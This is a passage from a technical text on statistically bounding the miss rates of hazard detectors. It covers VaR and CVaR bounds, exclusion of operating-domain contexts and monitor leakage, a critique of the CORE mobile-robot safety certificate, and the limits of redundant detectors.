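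A single sampled rate gives a poor bound on CVaR. If the highest miss rate among 59 sampled contexts is 2%, up to 5% of all contexts could still be worse, and without further information their miss rate could be 100%. The bound on the 90% CVaR is then the average of 2% and 100%, or 51%.

Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Risk Control*, use all the sampled values instead of one. Their method has four steps:

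1. Sort the n sampled miss rates from lowest to highest.
2. For each rank i, calculate a share bᵢ such that, with confidence 1 − δ, at least bᵢ of all contexts have a miss rate no higher than the i-th sampled one. This has to hold for every rank at once.
3. Construct the worst distribution that these shares allow. It moves every context up to the next sampled rate and gives the contexts beyond the highest sampled rate a miss rate of 1.
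4. Calculate the mean, VaR or CVaR of this distribution. Each is an upper bound on the true value.

The shares in step 2 don't depend on the detector because, for any continuous distribution, the true share of contexts below the i-th sampled rate follows a beta distribution with parameters i and n − i + 1. The classical Kolmogorov–Smirnov test makes the same allowance for error at every rank. This allowance is larger than necessary at the highest ranks, where the beta distribution is narrow. The Berk–Jones test adapts the allowance to each rank. Snell and colleagues developed a truncated version that ignores low ranks, which have little or no effect on CVaR. This gives tighter shares for the high ranks.

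They tested the methods on MS COCO photographs, using a network that lists which of 80 kinds of object appear in each one. The loss for a photograph combined missed and wrongly listed objects. The table gives bounds averaged over 1,000 random trials, with δ = 0.05.

| Method | Bound on VaR | Bound on CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Individual ranks | 0.166 | 0.454 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.287 | 0.971 |
| Berk–Jones | 0.179 | 0.453 |
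| Truncated Berk–Jones | Not reported | 0.419 |
| Actual values | 0.13–0.15 | 0.21–0.23 |

For one VaR chosen in advance, the single-rank method gave the tightest bound, about a quarter above the actual value. The best bound on CVaR was twice the actual value. Berk–Jones gives a slightly looser VaR bound but bounds every measure at once, so an assessor can choose a different measure after the test without adjusting δ.

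A developer can also use the method to choose a threshold, if they divide δ by the number of candidates. Choosing the threshold with the lowest bound on the mean gave bounds of 0.088 on the mean and 0.472 on CVaR. Choosing the one with the lowest bound on CVaR gave 0.107 on the mean and 0.453 on CVaR. A developer who cares about the worst cases should therefore choose the threshold by its CVaR bound, although the gain here was small.

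*Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2026) tightens the bounds by considering a finite batch of future cases. The n sorted calibration losses divide the range of possible losses into n + 1 bins. If all losses are independent and come from the same continuous distribution, every possible combination of bin counts for m future cases is equally likely.

For example, two calibration contexts with miss rates of 1% and 3% create three bins: up to 1%, from 1% to 3%, and above 3%. Two future contexts can fall into these bins in six ways, each with probability 1/6. The method raises each future rate to the top of its bin, calculates the VaR or CVaR for each arrangement, and takes the 1 − δ quantile of the results. For larger samples, it uses a random selection of arrangements.

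Shi and colleagues used 200 calibration losses and 500 test losses, with a risk limit of 0.4 and 90% confidence. On MS COCO, they averaged the VaR over levels from 85% to 95%. The actual risk differed from the limit by an average of 0.309 with the truncated Berk–Jones method and 0.066 with the new method. With the new method, the risk stayed within the limit in 90.4% of trials, close to the intended 90%. With the older method, it stayed within the limit in every trial, a sign that the method is too cautious. For CVaR, a competing method whose guarantee holds only for very large samples kept the risk within the limit in only 84% of trials.

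The main guarantee applies to the average or quantile of a batch of contexts, such as the next 500. Shi and colleagues treat the whole population as a limiting case. An engineer should use the population version for a safety claim about all future contexts.

Yeh and colleagues, whose training method reduced false alarms, also extend conformal risk control from the mean to CVaR. Their guarantee has no separate δ for the draw of calibration data, so it does not give a confidence level for the CVaR of any one calibrated detector.

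### When each context's miss rate is also an estimate

The bounds above assume that testers know the miss rate in each sampled context, but in practice they estimate it from a limited number of encounters. These estimates can be too low or too high. If a bad context has a miss rate of 2% and testers run 20 encounters there, they will see no misses two times in three. If testers run 100 encounters in each of 59 contexts, and every context has a miss rate of exactly 1%, the highest observed rate will be 4% or more about two times in three.

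Financial risk managers have the same problem. In *nested simulation*, an outer level generates market scenarios and an inner level estimates the expected loss in each. *A confidence interval procedure for expected shortfall risk measurement via two-level simulation* (2010) deals with CVaR, also called expected shortfall, and *Constructing Confidence Intervals for Value-at-Risk via Nested Simulation* (Zhu, 2025) deals with VaR. Zhu, Liu and Kuang (2025) note that much of the research provides only a single best estimate, although risk managers also need a range.

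For miss rates, testers can divide δ into δ₁ for the choice of contexts and δ₂ for the encounters within them. A bound on the 95% VaR then takes three steps:

1. Draw enough contexts that 0.95ⁿ ≤ δ₁.
2. Run independent encounters in each context and calculate its exact upper bound with confidence 1 − δ₂.
3. Report the highest of these bounds.

The reported bound can be too low only if every sampled context has a miss rate below the VaR, or if the bound for the worst sampled context is too low. The probability that the reported bound is too low is therefore at most δ₁ + δ₂. As with the bound for any mix of day and night, testers don't have to divide δ₂ among the contexts.

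The table shows three ways to support a 95% VaR of at most 1% with 95% overall confidence. All three require the detector to miss nothing.

| δ₁ | δ₂ | Contexts | Encounters in each | Total encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.045 | 0.005 | 61 | 528 | 32,208 |
| 0.025 | 0.025 | 72 | 368 | 26,496 |
| 0.005 | 0.045 | 104 | 309 | 32,136 |

Splitting δ equally minimises the total number of encounters. If travelling to a new site or waiting for fog takes the most time or money, testers should give most of δ to the contexts.

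For a test without misses, a combined calculation is more efficient. If the 95% VaR is above 1%, more than 5% of contexts have a miss rate above 1%. A random context then completes k encounters without a miss with a probability below 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.99ᵏ, so n contexts are enough if

(0.95 + 0.05 × 0.99ᵏ)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

With 368 encounters per context, this takes 60 contexts instead of 72. With one encounter per context, it takes 5,990 contexts but only 5,990 encounters in total. Many short visits therefore provide more evidence per encounter than a few long ones, which is useful if new contexts are easy to reach.

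### Detection functions that hold in most contexts

Each context also has its own detection function, because fog reduces detection more at 80 m than at 10 m. Lower detection probabilities are worse, so a planner needs a low quantile of them, rather than the high quantile used for miss rates. At each distance, a 5% quantile curve gives the detection probability that 95% of contexts reach or exceed.

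Flaw inspectors reached a similar conclusion about human performance. Meyer, Lareau and colleagues (2014), in *Review of Literature for Model Assisted Probability of Detection*, point out that a curve averaged over many inspection teams is too optimistic for some teams. They describe a 2012 proposal to use the 5% quantile instead, a curve that 95% of teams would achieve. Koh and Meeker (2019), in *Quantile POD for nondestructive evaluation with hit–miss data*, show how to estimate such curves when several operators inspect each crack. Their method also gives a range for the quantile, to allow for limited data.

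The difference can be large. Suppose the log-odds of detection at d metres are 6 − 0.04d + B, where B varies between contexts with a standard normal distribution. In the typical context, where B = 0, the detection probability falls to 90% at 95 m. The curve averaged over contexts falls to 90% at about 86 m, and the 5% quantile curve does so at 54 m.

Collecting more data does not remove this gap. As the data grow, a lower confidence curve for the average detection function approaches the average because sampling error shrinks, but the real differences between contexts, which the quantile curve accounts for, remain. For example, in their robot experiments, Ravichandran and colleagues measured an 85% detection rate on a set of images and used a lower bound of 75% at practically every distance. They acknowledge that assuming this bound holds in every context is not conservative.

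Even a quantile curve can mislead if it is valid only for each distance separately. With ten distances, a different 5% of contexts could fall below the curve at each one, so up to half of all contexts could fall below it somewhere. A planner that relies on the whole curve needs 95% of contexts to stay above it at every distance.

One solution is to divide the 5% among the ten distances and use a 0.5% quantile at each. With δ divided by ten as well, this takes 1,058 contexts if the lowest sampled value at each distance forms the curve. A better method gives each context a single score, much as *Perceive with Confidence* did with its worst viewpoint:

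1. Use separate data to choose a reference curve r(d) and a grid of distances.
2. In each of 59 new contexts, find the largest gap between the reference curve and the context's own curve p(d):

   s = max over d of [r(d) − p(d)].

3. Lower the reference curve everywhere by S, the largest of the 59 gaps.

With 95% confidence, at least 95% of contexts then have a detection function on or above r(d) − S at every distance on the grid. The proof is the same as for the highest miss rate, because each context contributes one number.

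Measuring the gaps in log-odds keeps the lowered curve's probabilities between 0 and 1. If the reference curve is 6 − 0.04d in log-odds and the largest gap is 2, the guaranteed curve is 4 − 0.04d, which gives a detection probability of 92% at 40 m and 55% at 95 m.

Between grid points, the planner can use the value at the next greater distance if detection never improves with distance. Ravichandran and colleagues make a similar assumption about their detection function, but this assumption can fail at close range. Their robot discards measurements within 3 m because nearby obstacles block the camera's view.

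The detection probabilities in each context are also estimates, so testers should replace them with exact lower bounds. They don't need to divide δ₂ among the grid distances, because only the bound at the largest true gap in the worst context has to hold. A single approach can therefore supply an image at every distance, even though these images are correlated. If the detector misses nothing and δ₁ = δ₂ = 0.025, 36 independent approaches in each of 72 contexts (2,592 in total) can show a detection probability of at least 90% at every grid distance in at least 95% of contexts.

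### Axioms for measuring risk

The choice between VaR and CVaR also raises the question of what a sensible measure of risk should do. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, imagine an agency that certifies robots. Before a robot may operate, its owner must deposit enough money to satisfy the agency that the owner can cover the possible costs. The size of the deposit is the robot's risk. Majumdar and Pavone argue that it should obey six axioms:

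| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If one robot costs at least as much as another in every outcome, its deposit is at least as large |
| Translation invariance | A certain extra cost raises the deposit by exactly that amount |
| Positive homogeneity | Doubling every cost doubles the deposit |
| Subadditivity | The deposit for two robots together is no larger than the sum of their separate deposits |
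| Comonotone additivity | If two costs always rise and fall together, their deposits add up exactly |
| Law invariance | Two robots with the same distribution of costs need the same deposit |

The mean, the maximum and CVaR satisfy all six. Majumdar and Pavone consider the mean too lenient, since few passengers would accept a car that avoids crashes only on average. The maximum is often too strict, because a car can rule out every crash only by not driving.

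The mean plus the variance of the loss, a popular risk measure in robotics, violates monotonicity. Suppose one controller has a loss of 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and another has 2, 2, 3 or 4 in the same four cases. The second never has a lower loss than the first, but it gets a better score, 3.44 against 3.75, because its losses vary less. A developer who ranked detectors this way could improve a detector's score by making it worse in its best context.

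VaR fails only subadditivity. Suppose a detector misses 10% of people in the 4% of contexts with fog, misses 10% of vehicles in a different 4% with low sun, and otherwise misses nothing. The 95% VaR is zero for each miss rate, but 10% for their sum, because 8% of contexts have one problem or the other. An assessor who used VaR to check people and vehicles separately would find no problem with either. The 95% CVaR is 8% for each rate and 10% for the sum, so it shows a problem whether the rates are checked separately or together.

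Majumdar and Pavone also give a more extreme example:

| Probability | Cost of option 1 | Cost of option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 | 1 |
| 40% | 2 | 1.99 |
| 20% | 3 | 10 billion |

The 70% VaR is 2 for the first option and 1.99 for the second, so a robot that minimised VaR would choose the second option, with its 20% chance of disaster, to reduce VaR by 0.01. CVaR strongly favours the first option. Banking regulators reached a similar view in 2014, when the Basel Committee replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines for market risk.

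Any measure that satisfies the first four axioms equals the highest mean cost over some set of probability distributions. For CVaR, this set contains every mix of contexts in which none is more than 1/(1 − β) times as common as it is now. Detector B's 90% CVaR of 115 is therefore the highest overall miss rate it could have if no context became more than ten times as common. The detector would reach this rate if half of all encounters took place on rainy nights and half in night fog.

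### The practical case for VaR

The example with a cost of 10 billion is less worrying for miss rates, which cannot exceed 1. Majumdar and Pavone assume that costs are in money, and they accept that limits on the probability of an event suit yes-or-no outcomes such as collisions. A VaR requirement is such a limit, since it restricts the share of contexts whose miss rate exceeds a given threshold.

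They also doubt whether subadditivity and comonotone additivity apply to every task. Both axioms concern diversification, in which one robot can make up for another's failure. A humanoid robot that must keep its torso upright and its gaze on a target cannot do these tasks separately, so the comparison has no clear meaning. Similarly, a train cannot make up for failing to detect a person at one crossing by detecting people well at another. Still, the problem in the example with fog and low sun arises even without diversification, so assessors should calculate VaR for all hazards together.

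VaR's main practical advantage is that it needs far less data than CVaR. If a detector misses nothing in any of n sampled contexts, up to about 3/n of all contexts could still have a miss rate of 1, at 95% confidence. The 95% CVaR could then be as high as (3/n)/0.05, or 60/n. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 60,000 contexts, even if testers know each context's miss rate exactly. Under the same assumption, 59 contexts are enough to show this for the 95% VaR. The methods of Snell and Shi do not remove this difference, because the uncertainty comes from contexts that nobody has sampled.

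Financial data can show a similar effect. *Uncertainty Comparison Between Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall* found that estimates of the 99% VaR are preferable to estimates of the 97.5% CVaR when extreme losses are more common. The comparison is not exact because miss rates have an upper limit, but rare contexts with near-total failure cause the same difficulty.

VaR achieves this saving by excluding the worst contexts from the claim. It is therefore a reasonable choice if the safety argument covers those contexts in another way, but CVaR is better if the system has to operate in them without further protection.

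### From contexts back to the overall miss rate

A VaR bound also limits the overall miss rate. In a share β of contexts the miss rate is at most VaR(β), and in the others it is at most 1, so

overall miss rate ≤ β · VaR(β) + (1 − β).

With CVaR, the worst contexts contribute their actual average instead of 1:

overall miss rate ≤ β · VaR(β) + (1 − β) · CVaR(β).

CVaR is never lower than VaR, so the overall miss rate is also at most CVaR(β). For the two detectors in the invented example, the limits at β = 90% are:

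| Limit based on | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| VaR alone | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| CVaR alone | 2.3% | 11.5% |
| VaR and CVaR | 2.03% | 2.95% |
| Actual overall miss rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The combined limit keeps the same δ if the VaR and CVaR bounds come from a single bound on the whole distribution, but their δs add up if the bounds are calculated separately.

With VaR alone, the uncovered contexts usually account for most of the bound on the overall miss rate. A 95% VaR of 1 in 1,000 limits the overall miss rate only to 5.1%, and the worst 5% of contexts contribute 5 percentage points of that. To meet the sign detector's limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ with VaR alone, the uncovered share would have to be below 2 × 10⁻⁴. Showing this would take at least 14,978 contexts, the same as the number of encounters needed in a direct test.

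Other evidence about the worst contexts can greatly lower the limit. If an independent argument, perhaps based on a second type of sensor, showed that the miss rate is at most 10% in every context, the 1 in the first formula would become 0.1. The overall limit would then fall from 5.1% to 0.6%, with no further testing of the other contexts.

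## Excluding contexts in which the detector cannot work

A VaR bound leaves out the worst contexts, so the safety argument must cover them separately. The operator can keep the system out of these contexts, or the system can keep operating there while engineers count every encounter as a miss in the risk budget.

Suppose a detector detects nothing in fog, fog is present for 2% of operating hours, and hazards are equally common in all weather. Operating in fog then adds 2 percentage points to the miss rate. This is 100 times the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for the taxiing aircraft's sign detector, so that system would have to stop operating in fog. A warehouse robot whose owner tolerates failure in 10% of runs could keep operating.

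### Leakage through a monitor

Stopping in fog removes the risk only if a monitor detects the fog. If fog is present for 2% of operating hours and the monitor catches 95% of those hours, 0.1% of all hours remain unprotected. This can add as much as 10⁻³ to the miss rate, five times the sign detector's limit. Even a monitor that caught 99% of foggy hours could use up the whole limit, leaving no allowance for misses in clear weather. Engineers therefore have to count undetected fog toward the limit, even if the system is designed to stop in fog.

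Both percentages are estimates. Suppose 10 of 500 randomly chosen hours were foggy, and the monitor caught 95 of 100 foggy hours, each from a different day. The exact upper bounds, each with 97.5% confidence, are 3.7% for the share of hours that are foggy and 11.3% for the share of foggy hours the monitor misses. With 95% confidence, leakage could be as high as 0.41%, about four times the simple estimate of 0.1%. Weather records can tighten the first bound, but tightening the second requires more tests in fog.

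A monitor that recognises every fog bank, but only after three minutes of each foggy hour, also fails to exclude 5% of foggy time. Responding to an exit from the operating domain takes time too. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) treats all later guarantees as void outside the certified domain, even if the robot could physically cope, and requires a minimal-risk response on leaving it. A train can brake to a halt, but an aircraft about to land has no equally simple response.

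The danger also depends on which hours the monitor fails to exclude. If it overlooks mainly thin fog, in which the detector misses 10% of hazards, those hours add only 10⁻⁴ to the miss rate. But if the monitor and detector use the same camera, a dirty lens or low sun can disable them together, and the monitor then overlooks the hours in which the detector misses the most hazards.

A more sensitive monitor lets the system run less often in excluded conditions, but it stops the system more often overall. If it also stops the system in 3% of clear hours, the operator loses 4.8% of all hours instead of 1.9%.

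*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), on vision-based landing, points out that the limits of a whole system's operating domain do not always match the limits of the data its network can handle. An airport can easily enforce a minimum visibility, for example, but a detector might fail above that minimum because a sign has too little contrast with wet concrete.

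### Leakage on public roads

An exclusion can fail to keep a vehicle out of the conditions it is meant to avoid, as happened with one of Waymo's driverless taxis. On 20 April 2026, the unoccupied car detected possibly impassable water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove on. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, the company used weather-related controls and map changes that same day to exclude further conditions with a raised flood risk. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

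A month later, an unoccupied Waymo car got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta, and the company suspended its service there (Claims Journal, 2026). The flooding came before any official weather alert, which is only one of the inputs to Waymo's monitoring. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) describes a car that drove into a flooded road at normal speed, got out by itself, and later got stuck in water under a bridge. Because one storm caused both failures, they are evidence about a single context.

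Tesla's driver assistance software, FSD, relies on cameras and has a monitor that should warn the driver when visibility is too poor for the cameras. In the crashes reviewed in NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the monitor either failed to detect conditions such as glare or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla estimated that an updated monitor might have affected three of nine incidents. The company's records included other crashes in which the monitor failed and FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

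These crashes show that the monitor and the detector can fail together, but they are not enough to calculate a leakage rate. Calculating one would require the number of hours driven in glare and similar conditions, with and without a warning. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's data and labels could have led to under-reporting.

### Charging excluded contexts to the budget

If the system keeps operating in an excluded context, engineers assume that it always fails there. Let γ be the probability that a run includes an excluded context, and f the probability of failure in a run without one. The total probability of failure is then at most

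γ + (1 − γ)f ≤ γ + f,

so f may be at most ε − γ. This step, which simply adds the probabilities of two ways to fail, is a union bound.

γ must have the same unit as ε. If 1% of rooms defeat the detector and a run passes through ten randomly chosen rooms, 9.6% of runs include at least one bad room. An engineer who used 1% as γ for a guarantee per run would understate the charge almost tenfold.

Counting excluded contexts against ε can be worthwhile if the detector has several chances to find each hazard. Suppose ε is 10% and one detection in three independent images is enough. Without exclusions, the detector may miss the hazard in at most 46% of images in any context. Reserving a third of ε for excluded contexts lowers this limit only to 41% in the remaining contexts, and allows the detector to fail completely in 3.3% of runs.

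### CORE and its undetected hazards

CORE, Ravichandran and colleagues' system for mobile robots, uses this kind of budget. It is meant for places where avoiding obstacles is not enough. For instance, a robot should not drive past a wet floor sign or between traffic cones, even if it physically can.

A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text, lists the unsafe regions in each camera image, such as "around the wet floor sign" or "between the cones". A second network finds these objects in the image, and depth measurements place the regions on a map with cells 20 cm wide. A controller then changes the robot's commands as little as possible while keeping it out of the unsafe cells. If the model misses the sign, the controller will not keep the robot away from it.

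The guarantee limits the probability that the robot ever enters an unsafe region it has not detected. Let r be the distance to the nearest such region. CORE's proof gives each distance a score,

c/(r + ℓ),

where c and ℓ are positive constants that the engineers choose. With the published values, c = 1 and ℓ = 0.1 m, the score is 0.24 at 4 m, 0.91 at 1 m and 10 on entry.

The theorem requires the robot to make enough observations to keep the expected score at or below c(ε − γ)/ℓ, which is 1 for ε = 0.1 and γ = 0. The score is 10 when the robot enters an unsafe region, so an expected score of 1 means that the probability of the robot being in one at that moment is at most 10%. This follows from Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity with mean μ reaches a level u with probability at most μ/u.

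Repeated observations are supposed to lower the expected score. If m(r) is the detection function, a region at distance r escapes k independent observations with probability (1 − m(r))ᵏ. The expected score after k observations is

∫ c/(r + ℓ) · (1 − m(r))ᵏ p₀(r)/Z dr,

where p₀ is the distribution of distances before the observations and Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the detector works better at close range, an undetected region is more likely to be far away after several observations, and the expected score falls.

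If the detection probability is the same at every distance, further observations change nothing after the rescaling, because (1 − m)ᵏ also appears in Z and cancels out. The formula assumes that an undetected region is within range, and such a detector provides no information about where it is. CORE's certificate uses an almost constant detection function, for which this formula is practically useless, so the certificate relies on another version of the calculation, which follows a robot heading straight for an unsafe region.

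### Why a limit at each moment is not enough

Markov's inequality applies to one moment, but a robot needs protection throughout its run. CORE's proof makes this step with Ville's inequality, which covers all moments together:

P(Mₜ ≥ u at any time t) ≤ E[M₀]/u.

Here M must be a non-negative supermartingale, a process whose expected next value, given the past, is never higher than its current value. *Time-Uniform Self-Normalized Concentration for Discounted Least Squares* (2026) stresses that the inequality needs one such process over time, not separate bounds that each hold at a single time.

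The proof in *SCARCE* (2026) uses this condition after stopping the process when it first reaches u. For a supermartingale, the expected value at that random time is no higher than at the start. Since the value on reaching u is at least u, the probability of reaching it is at most E[M₀]/u. A bound on the expected value at each fixed time would not be enough, because it does not bound the expected value at a time that depends on the process's past.

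CORE's theorem requires only the limit at each time, and this is not enough. Suppose a robot enters one new room after another. In each room, independently of the others, it has a 7.75% chance of entering an undetected unsafe region. Otherwise the nearest such region stays 4 m away. The expected score in every room is

0.0775 × 10 + 0.9225 × 0.24 ≈ 1,

so the robot meets the theorem's condition for ε = 0.1. Yet the probability that it has entered an unsafe region is 55% after ten rooms and 91% after thirty.

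The score in this example is not a supermartingale, because after a safe room it is 0.24 but its expected next value is 1. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their score may rise this way when it is low, but argue that it is then an e-process, a more general kind of process that also satisfies Ville's inequality, as *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) confirms.

However, *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value* (2023) defines an e-process as one whose expected value stays within the limit under every stopping rule. One such rule is to stop on first entering an unsafe region, or after ten rooms at the latest. Under this rule, the expected score in the example is about 5.6, above the limit of 1. The footnote therefore needs a proof that the robot's expected score stays within the limit under every stopping rule, and the theorem's condition does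 not provide one.

The technique CORE follows is more careful on this point. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023), by Cosner and colleagues, constructs a supermartingale and then bounds the risk over a fixed number of steps. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) notes that such a bound rises towards 1 over time. One would expect this of a robot that keeps meeting new hazards.

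Engineers can restore the guarantee by limiting the number of hazards in a run and adding up their risks. If the robot has at most a 1.6% chance of entering each unsafe region it approaches, the total risk is below 10% for a run with six such regions but could exceed 10% for a run with seven.

### Reworking the certificate

The 1.6% comes from CORE's own certificate. The certificate starts from a lower bound of 75% on the detection rate, which was measured at 85% on 100 images. If the images are independent, the exact binomial bound supports the 75% with about 99% confidence.

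The robot then heads straight for an unsafe region 4 m away at 0.35 m/s, which takes 11.4 seconds. Each observation takes about 3 seconds, so the robot has time for three. If each observation independently misses the region with probability 0.25, all three miss it with probability 0.25³, or 1.6%.

The certificate also counts the scores from late detections. With the published constants, the expected score is

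0.25 × 0.75 × 0.36 + 0.25² × 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25³ × 10 = 0.26.

Dividing by 10, the score on entry, gives a bound of 2.6%, well below the 10% allowed by the claim that 90% of runs are safe. But this calculation places the first observation at exactly 4 m, where one of the theorem's assumptions sets the detection probability to zero. Without that observation, the bound is 10.3%, which is slightly too high for the claim, though a slightly smaller ℓ would bring it back below 10%.

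The vision-language model also took longer per image in the experiments than the calculation assumed, averaging 4.1 to 4.4 seconds instead of 3. That leaves time for only two complete observations in 11.4 seconds. The robot would have to slow to about 0.30 m/s to be sure of a third.

The robot discards measurements within 3 m, and also those beyond 7 m because its depth estimates are poor there. An approach that starts at 4 m therefore has only 1 m of usable distance, which the robot covers in under 3 seconds. Starting at 7 m would restore the 4 m of usable distance, but the engineers would have to redo the calculation for that range.

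They would also have to change the theorem's assumptions. The theorem requires a detection function that never gets worse as the robot gets closer, and the paper argues that engineers can always lower a function until it has this shape. But if detection is impossible within 3 m, the only function that fits is zero at every distance.

Finally, the certificate assumes that one detection is enough, but CORE's map counts a cell as safe if at least half of the points recorded in it came from regions marked safe. In one failed trial, the model overlooked a wet floor sign and marked the floor as safe, so later images would have had to add enough unsafe points to outnumber the safe ones. If every image contributed equally to a cell, the model would have to detect the danger in at least two of three images. Images taken from nearer may contribute more points, which would make a late detection count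 for more.

| Assumption, with 75% detection per image | Probability of entering the region |
|---|---|
| One detection in three independent images is enough | 1.6% |
| One detection in two independent images is enough | 6.3% |
| Two detections in three independent images are necessary | 15.6% |
| All images of a region succeed or fail together | 25% |

None of these figures includes errors in placing a correctly identified region on the map. The 100-image test did not measure those errors, although they caused most of the failures on the real robot.

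### How the same data allow 1.6% and 25%

A detection rate of 75% can mean that the model misses a quarter of the images in every context, or that it always fails in a quarter of contexts and never in the others. In the second case, as with the undetectable signs, extra images do not help, and the robot enters the unsafe region in 25% of approaches. Between these extremes, some contexts defeat the model and the others cause occasional misses:

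| Contexts in which the model always fails | Misses per image elsewhere | All three images missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 21% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 17% | 10.4% |
| 25% | 0% | 25% |

All four rows have the same average, so a test with one image per context cannot distinguish them. If the model cannot work in one context in ten, the claim that 90% of runs are safe already fails.

The budget share γ is supposed to cover such contexts. In the main text, Ravichandran and colleagues assign it a third of the total risk, or 3.3% of runs when ε is 10%. In the appendix, which contains the calculation, they set γ to zero. They also give an alternative there, a "trivial certificate" of 75% safe runs that assigns the entire 25% risk to γ.

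With γ at 3.3%, the detection function must hold in 96.7% of contexts. Showing this with 95% confidence would take at least 89 randomly chosen contexts, even if testers knew the detection function in each. The paper's 100 images came from its own experimental setup, and it does not report detection rates by context. It therefore has no evidence for a γ of 3.3%, and its data better support the 75% certificate in the appendix.

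The certificate's other assumptions would allow a larger γ. If three independent observations all fail 1.6% of the time, up to 8.4 percentage points of the 10% budget remain for bad contexts. For runs with one hazard each, testers could support this larger γ with 13 independent images in each of 42 random contexts, if the model made no mistakes. A model with a true detection rate of 85% would almost certainly make some, and would need roughly 400 images per context to have a good chance of passing in all 42.

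### Comparing the claim with the trials

Ravichandran and colleagues tested CORE in a simulated warehouse, hospital and residential area. In six tasks, the ordinary controller's commands would have taken the robot into danger, for example close to a working forklift. They ran each task five times from random starting positions, and CORE prevented the unsafe behaviour in 28 of the 30 runs.

The paper treats this 93% as confirmation of the certificate. But 28 successes in 30 independent runs show, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is above 80%. A robot with a true failure rate of 15% would fail at most twice in 30 runs about 15% of the time. To demonstrate a 90% success rate at the same confidence level with two failures, the team would have needed 61 independent runs.

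The 30 runs are also not fully independent, because they come from only six tasks. Even if CORE had no difficulty with any of the six, and they were a random sample, it could still fail in up to 39% of contexts. The model overlooked the wet floor sign in one run but recognised it in the other four runs of that task, which is mild evidence against the worst case, where the model fails every time in a given context.

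On a real four-legged robot, CORE prevented unsafe behaviour in 13 of 15 runs. This is compatible with a true success rate of 90%, but the lower bound is only 64%.

The trials are much better evidence that CORE is useful. A version that set its safety rules before seeing the surroundings succeeded in only 5 of the 30 simulated unsafe runs, and a system that only avoided obstacles succeeded in none. The tasks also gave the robot more opportunities to fail than most trips would, because the controller was always steering it toward danger.

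For a target as loose as a 10% failure rate, testing complete runs is also simpler than proving a certificate. If the robot completed 29 runs without a failure, each in a new, randomly chosen context, this would support the 90% claim with 95% confidence. The test would include the effects of delays, mapping errors and linked observations without having to model them.

### Rules for honest exclusion

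Testers should define the excluded contexts before they see any results. Suppose a detector misses 1% of hazards in every context, and testers run 50 encounters in each of 100 contexts. By chance, about 60 contexts will have no misses. If the testers then declare the other 40 outside the operating domain, they are left with about 3,000 encounters without a miss and can calculate an upper bound of 0.1% on the miss rate, a tenth of the true rate. They could probably find a plausible reason for many of the exclusions, such as rain or a low sun.

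The definition should also use quantities that the system can measure in service. A limit such as "visibility below 200 m at the nearest weather station" prevents arguments after an accident about whether the fog was "heavy". *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) describes conditions such as rain, fog and snow through attributes with units and limits. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg et al., 2025) defines the whole operating domain in a configuration language, which helps engineers keep it consistent and traceable from development to assessment.

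An operator who discovers a new danger in service should immediately exclude the conditions where it occurs, as Waymo did with flood-prone roads. As with a repair to the detector, however, the old misses must stay in the test record, and bounding the miss rate in the narrower domain requires new encounters.

The frequency of excluded contexts, and an upper bound on it, must come from data on the place and season in which the system will operate. Test recordings are a poor source because testers often seek out fog or avoid it.

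A test report should state how many encounters the testers removed, under which rule, and how many misses those encounters contained. Suppose a test of 10,000 encounters includes 200 in fog with 60 misses, and 9,800 in other weather with 2 misses. The second group alone gives an upper bound of 0.064% on the miss rate. Adding the earlier bound of 0.41% for fog that leaks past the monitor raises the total to 0.48%, with at least 90% confidence. Most of that total comes from leakage, so a better monitor, or more tests of the existing one in fog, would reduce it far more than a better detector for clear weather.

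## Reaching rates too small to test directly

Demonstrating a limit of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour by direct testing would take about 30 million failure-free hours. Engineers who need to show a rate this low usually use one of two indirect methods. The first is to combine several detectors and multiply their miss rates, which is valid only if the detectors fail independently. The second is to simulate rare failures, which is valid only if the simulator produces the same failures as the real world, at the same rates.

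### Two detectors for one hazard

Suppose two detectors look for the same hazard, and the machine stops if either reports it. The system misses the hazard only if both detectors do. If each has a miss rate of p, the outcome of each (1 for a miss, 0 for a hit) has a variance of p(1 − p). The correlation between the two outcomes is therefore

φ = (P(both miss) − p²) / (p(1 − p)),

which rearranges to

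P(both miss) = p² + φp(1 − p).

With p = 10⁻³ and independent detectors, both miss one hazard in a million. Even a correlation of φ = 0.01 raises the joint miss rate to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, eleven times the independent rate, because once one detector has missed a hazard, the other misses it with a probability of 1.1% instead of 0.1%.

Correlated misses also limit the gain from improving both detectors. If both improve to p = 10⁻⁴ and φ stays at 0.01, the joint miss rate falls tenfold, to about 10⁻⁶, whereas it would fall a hundredfold if the misses were independent. For small p the joint rate is close to φp, so adding the second detector reduces misses by a factor of at most 1/φ.

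Measuring the correlation also takes about as many encounters as testing the pair directly. To show with 95% confidence that the second detector misses at most 1.1% of the hazards that the first one misses, testers need to see it catch 271 such hazards without a miss. The first detector misses only one hazard in 1,000, so collecting them takes about 271,000 encounters. Testing the pair directly against a limit of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ takes about 272,000.

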